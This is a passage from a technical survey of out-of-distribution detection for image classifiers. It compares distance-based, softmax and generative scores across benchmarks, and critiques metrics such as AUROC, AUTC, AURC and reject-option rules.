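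| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0, 90.7 | 80.3, 77.8 | 83.3, 90.1 | 76.0, 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2, 89.7 | 58.7, 69.4 | 61.9, 74.7 | 55.4, 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4, 73.9 | 46.3, 66.0 | 54.3, 69.3 | 49.7, 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8, 92.2 | 80.2, 82.9 | 82.6, 88.1 | 77.0, 86.4 |
| kNN | 90.6, 93.0 | 80.2, 82.4 | 81.6, 93.2 | 71.1, 90.2 |
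| ASH | 75.3, 78.5 | 78.2, 80.6 | 82.4, 93.9 | 78.2, 95.7 |
| OpenGAN | 53.7, 54.6 | 66.0, 67.9 | 59.8, 73.2 | – |

The kNN score ranks first of 20 post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K's. The plain Mahalanobis distance ranks 17th on ImageNet-1K, barely above chance, while the relative Mahalanobis distance ranks fourth. ASH ranks first on ImageNet-1K but does badly on CIFAR-10. Training a network for distance-based scoring doesn't guarantee better detection either. CIDER, which is trained this way, has an AUROC of 73.1% on CIFAR-100's near-OOD data, seven points below the softmax baseline.

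These rankings also depend on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with the transformers ViT and Swin, the relative distance improved and ASH got much worse. The benchmark predates Mahalanobis++, so its low figures for the plain distance may partly reflect uneven feature lengths.

OpenGAN is the closest method in the table to a generative one. It trains a generative adversarial network on the classifier's feature vectors. A generator produces artificial vectors, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's output is the OOD score. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD data, OpenGAN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across training runs. OpenGAN computes no likelihood and reconstructs no images, so its poor results are weak evidence about flows or diffusion models.

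Zhang and colleagues left likelihood-based methods out of their benchmark because it is meant for users who already have a classifier, and generative detectors need their own architectures and training. They add that, to their knowledge, such detectors had not been shown to scale to ImageNet and were generally less competitive. They may well be right, but their benchmark can't provide evidence for this because it doesn't test these methods.

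### Rankings that change with the data

An earlier, smaller study also found no stable winner. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD data. They then repeated the experiment with only 10% of the training images. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC.

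| Training images | Tuned on OOD images | Better than softmax | Better than ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | 14 | 12 |
| 10% | no | 7 | 3 |
| All | yes | 14 | 11 |
| 10% | yes | 10 | 6 |

The Mahalanobis distance wins most comparisons with all the data, but ODIN wins most with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which has about 131,000 distinct entries for 512 features and is hard to estimate from 5,000 images. Their simpler distance, the average squared Euclidean distance to stored images of the nearest class, beat the Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs in the low-data setting but on only 4 with all the data.

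They also built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that neither type of score is better in every case. Each dataset has two classes that both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule separate perfectly.

In the first case, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it is more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point. Scoring by softmax confidence therefore gives an AUROC of 0%, while scoring by distance to the nearest training point gives 100%.

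In the second case, the OOD points lie near the boundary and the ID data are widely spread, with a few stray training points right beside the OOD points. Softmax now scores 100%, while the distance method scores 32.5% because the OOD points are so close to those stray training points.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and suggest studying narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Their experiments do not include generative models, but the argument applies to them too, since how well a likelihood detects OOD inputs also depends on the pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets.

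### Medical images

On medical images, the plain Mahalanobis distance rises from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on three classifiers. One separates dividing cells in tumour samples from lookalikes and other tissue, another identifies the instrument in gallbladder surgery videos, and the third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. Near-OOD data include other tumour types, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours.

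The table gives near-OOD results in per cent. ViM combines the energy score with the length of the feature vector's component in low-variance directions.

| Score | Cells, AUROC | Surgery, AUROC | Brains, AUROC | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 12 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 49 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 51 |
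| kNN | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 63 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 63.9 | 80 |
| Softmax | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 92 |

The top result is the least trustworthy, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the method on images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The method measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers and needs OOD examples to decide how much weight to give each layer. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the tuning and test images show different classes, it came last on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data.

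Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call its results potentially misleading, because it mostly detects covariate shift. It almost perfectly separated cells from another species and another scanner. It did much worse on a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution, where only the image content differed.

Even without that method, distances clearly beat classifier outputs here. Methods based on classifier outputs had an average AUROC of 34% on the surgery dataset, because the classifier could be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery, which show other instruments. The features of these instruments lay mostly near those of graspers.

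Distances aren't reliable on these videos either. On the surgery benchmark's far-OOD data, which show bowel polyps and eye operations, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 51% and kNN only 38%.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that distance scores do better on medical images because these images vary less than photographs and fall into fewer classes, which could make their features more compact. The standard deviation of pixel intensity is about 0.15 for the cell and surgery images and 0.23 for ImageNet. They leave the explanation to future research, and it is still a guess because it rests on only three medical classifiers.

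### Newer results on ImageNet

Distance scores can improve a lot on ImageNet when they receive more information from the network. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, address the same loss as their Catalyst method, which comes from averaging each activation map into a single feature. DAVIS adds the map's standard deviation *σ* to its average *μ*:

*h* = *μ* + γ*σ*

With γ = 1, the map (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the map (0, 0, 0, 4) gives 2.7, instead of both giving the same value. For a Swin-B network, this change lowered kNN's average FPR95 over five far-OOD datasets from 69.1% to 37.2%. The best other method in the comparison reached 49.6%.

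With Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, two fairly recent designs, kNN was the best score to combine with DAVIS. With ResNet-50 and other older networks, an energy-based score did better. On near-OOD data, Hassan and colleagues report that FPR95 fell by 26% for Swin-B, 12% for ConvNeXt-B and 3% for ResNet-50. Their far-OOD percentages are relative to the earlier value, so the near-OOD ones probably are too. They do not test generative models, and their stated reason for preferring classifiers is that generative models assign high likelihoods to simple OOD images.

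### Unequal conditions

A distance score computed on a classifier's features benefits from class labels, because the network learns from them which differences between images matter. A flow trained on pixels must learn this from the images alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from a classifier instead of pixels, its detection improved greatly, so much of the advantage that papers credit to distance may come from the features.

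Pretraining can give a network direct knowledge of the OOD classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC than the others, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same. The near-OOD set SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so results on it, including some for Mahalanobis++, may also benefit from this pretraining.

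The two kinds of score are also usually tested on images of different sizes. Most tests of generative scores use images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, while an ImageNet classifier typically receives 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values. Comparing distance and generative scores on small versions of ImageNet puts such a classifier at a disadvantage. Tuning on OOD data can also favour whichever method has the most settings to adjust.

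### What a classifier leaves out

A fairer benchmark might still find that distance scores win, but these scores cannot use information their network has discarded. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, so it has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else. A distance score measures whether an input has unusual features, which does not establish whether the input comes from another distribution.

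A network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by detecting only fur. Dogs also have fur, and if a dog's feature vector matches a cat's, no distance or density estimate in feature space can separate them.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. With dogs as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, and in a plot the dogs' features almost completely overlapped those of the cats. The problem is unusually severe with only three classes, because a network that also had to recognise foxes and wolves would need finer features.

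They therefore also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and divided the errors of the Mahalanobis distance into two main parts.

1. **Indistinguishable features.** They trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using examples of both. Its remaining error on held-out images serves as an estimate of what no feature-based detector could avoid.
2. **Irrelevant features.** They used ID and OOD data to choose a small set of principal components, and measured the Mahalanobis distance in these directions alone. The improvement shows how much the other directions had obscured the difference.

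The second part can be large even when the features contain a clear signal. Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and the OOD data are shifted by 3 along one of them. Squared distance along that direction alone has an AUROC of 97%. Summed over all 100 directions, squared distance averages 100 for ID inputs and 109 for OOD inputs. The random variation from the other 99 directions is larger than this gap, so AUROC falls to about 67%.

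On ImageNet, choosing the right directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all the error that a better distance could remove. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect, so a user who doesn't know the OOD data can't choose the right directions in advance. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but on the transformers it performed little or no better than the plain distance.

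Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call the first kind of error irreducible. A curved boundary might separate OOD features that lie in the middle of the ID features, even though a linear classifier can't. The test also covers only the final feature vector. DAVIS recovers useful information from just before the averaging step, and earlier layers hold more. But that extra information may not help much with the dogs. In Gutbrod and colleagues' cell images, earlier layers helped mostly with changes of scanner and species, and much less when only the cell type changed.

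### Larger networks and combined scores

Larger networks trained on more data have better features for detection, but the improvement is slow. The largest network Li and colleagues tested is a version of DINOv2, which learns from a very large image collection without labels. Its error from indistinguishable features was still above 5% in separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The best of six detectors, which included the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, always did worse than the linear classifier with access to OOD data. As with the smaller networks, much of the gap came from irrelevant directions.

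With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the softmax score wrongly accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56% with the large DINOv2 network. Using the largest logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

Combining a distance with a classifier output is another common remedy. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They conclude that hybrid scores can improve results on some benchmarks but can't recover a difference that is missing from both the features and the logits.

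A combined score can also perform worse than the better of its components. On surgical videos with moderate smoke, Gutbrod and colleagues found that ViM did markedly worse than its distance component alone, because the energy score it adds had an AUROC of only 24%.

Training on examples of OOD data has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a varied set of outliers. This improved detection on most datasets, but accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

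### Limits of the generative alternative

In principle, a model of the whole image avoids the problem with the dogs, because it isn't restricted to features that separate the classes. Li and colleagues still reject generative models as a general solution. Like Zhang and Wischik, they hold that detection requires a comparison with the density of OOD inputs, which a model of the ID data doesn't provide.

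They illustrate this in one dimension, with ID data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable centre *m*. The best fit to the ID data is *m* = 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Moving *m* towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises AUROC to 92%, because the score then rises steadily from left to right.

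The example depends on knowing where the OOD data lie. If they were centred on −2, the badly fitting model would have an AUROC of 8%, while the correct one would still have 86%. Someone without OOD data would do better to keep the correct model.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. Among RealNVP flows trained on CelebA, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved as the likelihood of faces rose, then worsened at the highest likelihoods. In another test, they modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis distance uses, and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did so, the likelihood of ID data fell while AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. With the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary Euclidean distance, so this result counts against the Mahalanobis distance as much as against generative models.

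They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an ImageNet-scale diffusion model that generates 256 × 256 images. Its training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. This result doesn't directly test scores such as LMD, which compare an image with its restored copy using perceptual features. But the model often accurately restored noised textures it had never trained on, and a reconstruction score would have trouble with such images too.

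### Broader features and relevant differences

One reply to Li and colleagues is to use features that didn't come from a narrow classification task. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same size on ImageNet: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2 with a linear classifier on top. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every detection test. CLIP clearly beat it on far-OOD data but had mixed results on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues used the softmax score and the largest logit rather than distance scores, so their comparison supports using broader features but doesn't show how much distance scores gain from them.

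An extra training task can have a similar effect on a small network. RotPred, a method in the same benchmark, also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was higher than the softmax baseline's on far-OOD data (88.4% vs. 77.8%) but lower on near-OOD data (76.4% vs. 80.3%). Recognising an object's usual orientation may help with digits and textures, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of object from another.

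Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, but argue that it doesn't remove the mismatch between learning features and detecting a new distribution. Broad features also include more directions that are irrelevant to any one task, a problem ReMaD is meant to reduce.

Another reply is that a detector should ignore differences that don't affect the task. In the surgical videos, moderate smoke was hard to detect partly because it often appeared away from the instruments. If the classifier still names the instrument correctly, an alarm would be useless. Gutbrod and colleagues expect smoke to affect the features more when the task is to recognise organs, which smoke can hide.

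A generative model has no such filter. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures this will score any dog as far more anomalous than any cat. That difference is a distraction for someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

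Current classifiers aren't good at ignoring irrelevant changes either. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred, restyled and newly collected ImageNet pictures as ID, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. They consider it a mistake to flag such images, because withholding the classifier's answer on every flagged image also discards correct answers.

The relevance argument can also weaken some of the evidence against classifiers. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another wrongly accepts about 95% of OOD inputs from SNLI. However, SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, but its sentences are based on image captions. If the model classifies these inputs correctly, accepting them may be right.

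A detector can justifiably ignore a change of appearance within a known class because the change is irrelevant to the task, but most benchmarks test whether it can find new classes, such as dogs. When a classifier labels a dog "cat", the error matters to the user, and a detector cannot recognize it from the features that led to it.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would separate the choice of representation from the choice of score, since existing comparisons mostly vary both at once. Researchers could apply kNN, the Mahalanobis distance, a flow and a diffusion model to the same frozen features, then repeat the test on raw pixels. This would show which score works better on a given representation, and how much the network's features help each score.

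The comparison should also control for labels. Training a network with and without labels on the same images would show how much the labels help. If a distance uses a separate mean for each class, the generative model should receive the class labels too. Networks pretrained on outside data should be compared separately, using only OOD classes that are absent from the pretraining data. This condition should also apply to the networks used in perceptual distances such as LPIPS.

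All methods would receive images of the same size and the same tuning budget, and tuning would use either no OOD data or only OOD classes that do not appear in the test. Because rankings change so much, the test would need several kinds of ID data, large and small training sets, and separate results for new classes and changed appearance. It would also help to apply the linear classifier of Li and colleagues to each representation. If the classifier separates the data well and the detectors don't, the scores need improvement, but if both fail, the problem is more likely the representation.

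## Do the standard metrics measure useful detection?

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs. The detector's users need more than a good ranking, because they have to set a threshold, respond to the alarms and deal with the errors it misses.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC lets researchers compare detectors before anyone has decided how to use them. It needs no threshold and no estimate of how common OOD inputs will be, and its value doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare a detector that uses Mahalanobis distances, which can be in the thousands, with one that uses softmax probabilities, which never exceed 1. Taking the logarithm of every distance would leave AUROC unchanged. Nearly every paper reports AUROC, so readers can compare a new result with older ones on the same data.

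AUROC can also be averaged across OOD datasets. If a detector has an AUROC of 90% on one OOD dataset and 70% on another, with the same ID images, its AUROC on an equal mixture of the two is exactly 80%, because AUROC is the share of pairs of one ID and one OOD image that the detector orders correctly.

AUROC has these advantages because it does not depend on the choice of threshold, how rare OOD inputs are, or the classifier's mistakes. Critics have objected to each of these omissions and proposed other metrics, which also have problems.

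### One threshold for all OOD data

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks treat each pair of ID and OOD datasets as a separate task, whereas a user has to choose one threshold without knowing which OOD inputs will appear. Some metrics, such as the lowest detection error over all thresholds, set the threshold separately for each OOD dataset. FPR95, as defined here, doesn't have this problem because its threshold depends only on ID data.

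To show the effect of using a single threshold, they tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP trains the network to preserve distances between inputs and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty increases away from its training data. The last two columns give the share of OOD images that each detector missed. All values are percentages.

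| Detector | OOD data | AUROC | AUTC | Missed, threshold from ID data | Missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| ODIN | LSUN | 97.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| ODIN | SVHN | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 | 17.0 |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| SNGP | LSUN | 99.1 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SNGP | SVHN | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

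The threshold set on ID data flags 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. With it, ODIN misses 4% of Tiny ImageNet images but 51% of SVHN images, although its AUROC on SVHN is 90%. The other threshold makes the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, the validation set. It catches far more OOD images but flags 20% of CIFAR-10 images with ODIN and 16% with SNGP.

#### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want a metric that rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, since a wide gap leaves more room for error in choosing the threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, let *A*(λ) be the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at threshold λ, and *M*(λ) the share of OOD inputs that it misses. The Area Under the Threshold Curve is

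AUTC = ½ [ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *A*(λ) dλ + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *M*(λ) dλ ]

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID input a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0%, and one that gives random scores has an AUTC of 50%.

The two integrals have a simple meaning. The area under *A* equals the average ID score, and the area under *M* equals 1 minus the average OOD score, so

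AUTC = ½ (1 + average ID score − average OOD score)

AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages and ignores how much the scores overlap. Suppose one detector gives every ID input 0.45 and every OOD input 0.55. It separates them perfectly, but its AUTC is 45%. A second detector gives 80% of ID inputs a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, and does the reverse for OOD inputs. It misclassifies at least one input in five at any useful threshold, yet it gets a much better AUTC of 20%.

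The table shows the same conflict. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC, but ODIN has the higher AUROC and misses 4% of the images, compared with 14% for SNGP at the same rate of false alarms.

Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If the first detector passes its scores through a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.5, so that 0.45 becomes 0.007 and 0.55 becomes 0.993, its AUTC falls from 45% to 0.7%. The inputs stay in the same order, so the detector can still make exactly the same decisions. This is a serious drawback for distances and log-likelihoods, which have to be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. If ID distances average 100, OOD distances average 200 and the largest distance is 1,000, dividing by the largest gives an AUTC of 45%. A single new input at a distance of 10,000 would become the new divisor and raise AUTC to 49.5%.

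Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to rescaling, weights both kinds of error equally, and penalises scores that are calibrated probabilities, since these should often lie between the extremes of 0 and 1. They leave to future research whether a wider gap makes detection more reliable on new data. Their other recommendation, which has fewer drawbacks, is to report both error rates at one fixed threshold, set on ID data or on separate OOD data, and to use that threshold for every OOD dataset in the test.

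### Rare OOD inputs

Most benchmarks contain about as many OOD images as ID images, or more, but in use OOD inputs may be rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, *D* the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and *A* the share of ID inputs that it flags. The precision, or share of alarms that are genuine, is

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*A*)

The two-Gaussian detector from the survey of metrics flags 75% of OOD inputs at the threshold where it flags 5% of ID inputs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 75 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 13% of the flagged inputs are OOD. The table shows how this and other metrics change with the OOD share at the same threshold. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between the predictions and the true labels, rescaled here so that random guessing gives 50%. All values are percentages.

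| OOD share | AUROC | Precision | *F*<sub>1</sub> | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 | 94 | 83 | 86 |
| 10 | 91 | 63 | 68 | 82 |
| 1 | 91 | 13 | 22 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 1.5 | 3 | 55 |

A user who finds 13% too low can raise the threshold. At 2.51, the detector catches 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 60 false alarms, so half of its alarms are genuine. AUROC does not show whether this is possible. The detector with the two spreads swapped has the same AUROC but catches only 2 of the 100 at the threshold that gives 60 false alarms. When OOD inputs are rare, only the extreme end of the ID scores matters, and AUROC gives that region little weight.

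#### The 2026 study of imbalance

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, examined how the share of anomalies affects AUROC, AUPR, *F*<sub>1</sub> and MCC. Their tests concern anomaly detection, but the arithmetic is the same for OOD detection. In the benchmarks they cover, the share ranges from 0.19% in a collection of time series to 90% in the one-class version of CIFAR-10. In MVTec, a set of factory images, 73% of the test images have a defect, but only 3% of the pixels are defective.

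In the first test, which used random predictions, AUPR followed the share of anomalies, as expected, while AUROC and MCC averaged 50% at every share. However, when one class was rare, AUROC varied a lot between runs and could reach about 75% by chance.

The number of anomalies probably explains this better than imbalance, the explanation Hermary and colleagues give. If a test has one anomaly and the scores are random, every AUROC from 0 to 100% is about equally likely, so the average deviation from 50% is 25 points. With 100 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 3 points. An AUROC from a test with few OOD inputs therefore needs an error margin, whatever proportion of the test they make up.

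They also mapped each metric against the true positive and true negative rates, and found that AUPR can reach 75% in a balanced test even if the detector finds no anomalies. This seems to come from how they computed the area. If a detector flags nothing, joining the two ends of its precision–recall curve with a straight line gives 75%, while average precision, the other common estimate, gives 50%. Two papers can therefore report different AUPR values for the same predictions.

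Precision at a realistic OOD share describes the user's workload better than AUROC, but the user has to know that share, which can differ between hospitals or change over time. If papers reported *D* and *A* at several thresholds, readers could compute the precision for their own case. For rare OOD inputs, some of these thresholds would have to give very low false-alarm rates. Estimating such rates takes many ID images, since a rate of 0.1% means only ten false alarms in 10,000 images.

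### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Many papers present OOD detection as a way to prevent silent classifier errors, but they test whether a detector recognises images from another dataset. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that such papers should test for the errors directly. The two aims conflict. In the usual test, a detector scores better for accepting an ID image that the classifier gets wrong. If the test counts images with changed appearance as OOD, the detector also scores better for rejecting one that the classifier gets right.

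One recommended metric is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a system ranks five inputs from most to least trusted, and its classifier gets the third and fifth wrong. Accepting one input, then two, and so on gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so AURC is about 20%. If the two errors were ranked last, it would be 13%. AURC can't reach zero unless the classifier makes no errors, so it measures the detector and the classifier together.

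AUROC for separating right from wrong answers can mislead when a method changes the classifier, because each classifier then has its own set of errors. By this measure, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, beat a softmax score averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the classifier. But the training for the averaged score also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score had the better AURC on both CIFAR datasets.

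Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on ordinary test images and several kinds of shift. The table gives AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test data | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14 | 21 |
| New subclasses of known groups | 70 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69 | 83 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
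| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes: SVHN | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with two of the three sets of new classes, but it was worse than softmax at catching the classifier's errors on known classes. On ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, its AURC was 188, against 86 for softmax (lower is better). No method in the study beat the softmax baselines across all kinds of shift. The study didn't include the relative Mahalanobis distance and is older than Mahalanobis++.

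Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical error that can make softmax scores look worse than they are. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and very confident transformers produce many probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 94.9% with 64 bits and 85.9% with 32. Some reported advantages of distance scores over a transformer's softmax score may therefore be partly due to rounding.

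AURC depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so it lacks one of AUROC's main strengths. The best possible AURC, from a classifier that makes no errors on ID inputs and a detector that ranks every OOD input last, is 153 on the table's scale if half of the inputs are OOD and 5 if 10% are. AURC values from test sets with different proportions of OOD inputs are therefore not comparable, and the high values for SVHN don't necessarily mean that SVHN is hard to detect.

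The metric also doesn't fully combine the two tasks in this study. When Jaeger and colleagues test new classes, they leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so that these errors don't obscure the effect of the new classes. They therefore measure how well a detector catches each kind of failure separately, but not both at once.

### The best score for rejecting inputs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, ask what a system should do if it knew both distributions exactly. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about *x* if *x* is an ID input, and let *g*(*x*) = *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) be the likelihood ratio. A wrong label costs 1, rejecting an ID input costs *a*, and accepting an OOD input costs *b* more than rejecting it. Comparing the expected cost of accepting with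 that of rejecting gives a simple rule: reject *x* when

*r*(*x*) + *b* · π/(1 − π) · *g*(*x*) > *a*

Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 5, so that the factor in front of *g* is 0.56.

| Input | *r* | *g* | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.16 | accept |
| Clear but possibly OOD | 0.05 | 1 | 0.61 | reject |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | reject |

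A score based on *r* alone doesn't separate the first two inputs, and one based on *g* alone would rate the third as the most trustworthy. Franc and colleagues also prove that the optimal score has the same form, *r* plus a multiple of *g*, when the user sets limits on error rates instead of costs. The likelihood ratio alone therefore generally isn't the best basis for rejecting inputs, even though it gives the highest possible AUROC.

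They demonstrate the conflict with one-dimensional data. Three known classes are centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3. Each system must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. OSCR is the area under the curve that plots the correct classification rate against the share of OOD inputs accepted. All values are percentages.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR | Error on accepted ID inputs |
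|---|---|---|---|
| *g* only | 88 | 82 | 15.7 |
| *r* + 0.2*g* | 86 | 83 | 14.3 |
| *r* only | 76 | 86 | can't meet the limits |
| *r* and *g*, best weight | 88 | 86 | 13.3 |

Of the three scores that meet the limits, the one with the best AUROC lets through the most classification errors. The OOD inputs lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier is most certain, while many of its errors occur around 0, between the first two classes. OOD inputs almost never occur around 0, so *g* gives the ambiguous inputs there the lowest scores.

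Franc and colleagues criticise OSCR because it doesn't reflect how many ID inputs the system rejects. The criticism holds for their definition, which computes the correct classification rate over accepted ID inputs only. The usual definition divides by all ID inputs, so rejecting more of them lowers the value.

The conflict also occurs with real detectors, though it is not always strong. The next table uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Each system had to accept at least 80% of ID images and at most 21% of OOD images. Values are in per cent.

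| Score | AUROC | Error on accepted ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.1 | 0.68 |
| ViM | 87.2 | 1.23 |
| kNN | 89.6 | 0.67 |
| kNN and softmax | 89.6 | 0.65 |

ViM and softmax have nearly the same AUROC, but ViM lets through almost twice as many errors. Adding softmax to kNN prevents only about one more error per 7,700 accepted images, because the classifier is so accurate that few errors remain to prevent. The comparison also favours the combination, because the metric uses the weight that performs best on the same labelled ID and OOD images used for evaluation.

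A user can't find the right weight from ID data alone. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no learning method that uses only ID data can guarantee a nearly optimal system for every possible OOD distribution, because the same training images are compatible with many kinds of OOD data, which require different decisions. Their method adds a sample of unlabelled inputs, for example inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, and estimates *g* from it. If OOD inputs are rare, the sample has to be large to contain enough of them, and later OOD inputs may still be of another kind.

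### Joint metrics and changed rankings

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose two metrics for systems with two scores, one for detecting OOD inputs and one for predicting errors. The system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) uses these definitions:

precision = (correctly classified ID inputs accepted) / (all inputs accepted)

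recall = (correctly classified ID inputs accepted) / (all ID inputs)

This metric is the highest *F*<sub>1</sub> that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test has 1,000 ID and 500 OOD inputs, and the system accepts 800 correctly classified ID inputs, 50 misclassified ones and 150 OOD inputs. Precision and recall are both 80%, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is also 80%.

DS-AURC extends the risk–coverage curve to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs accept the same share of ID inputs, so the metric uses the lowest risk at each level of coverage and averages these risks. Accepted OOD inputs count as errors, and misclassified ID inputs stay in the test.

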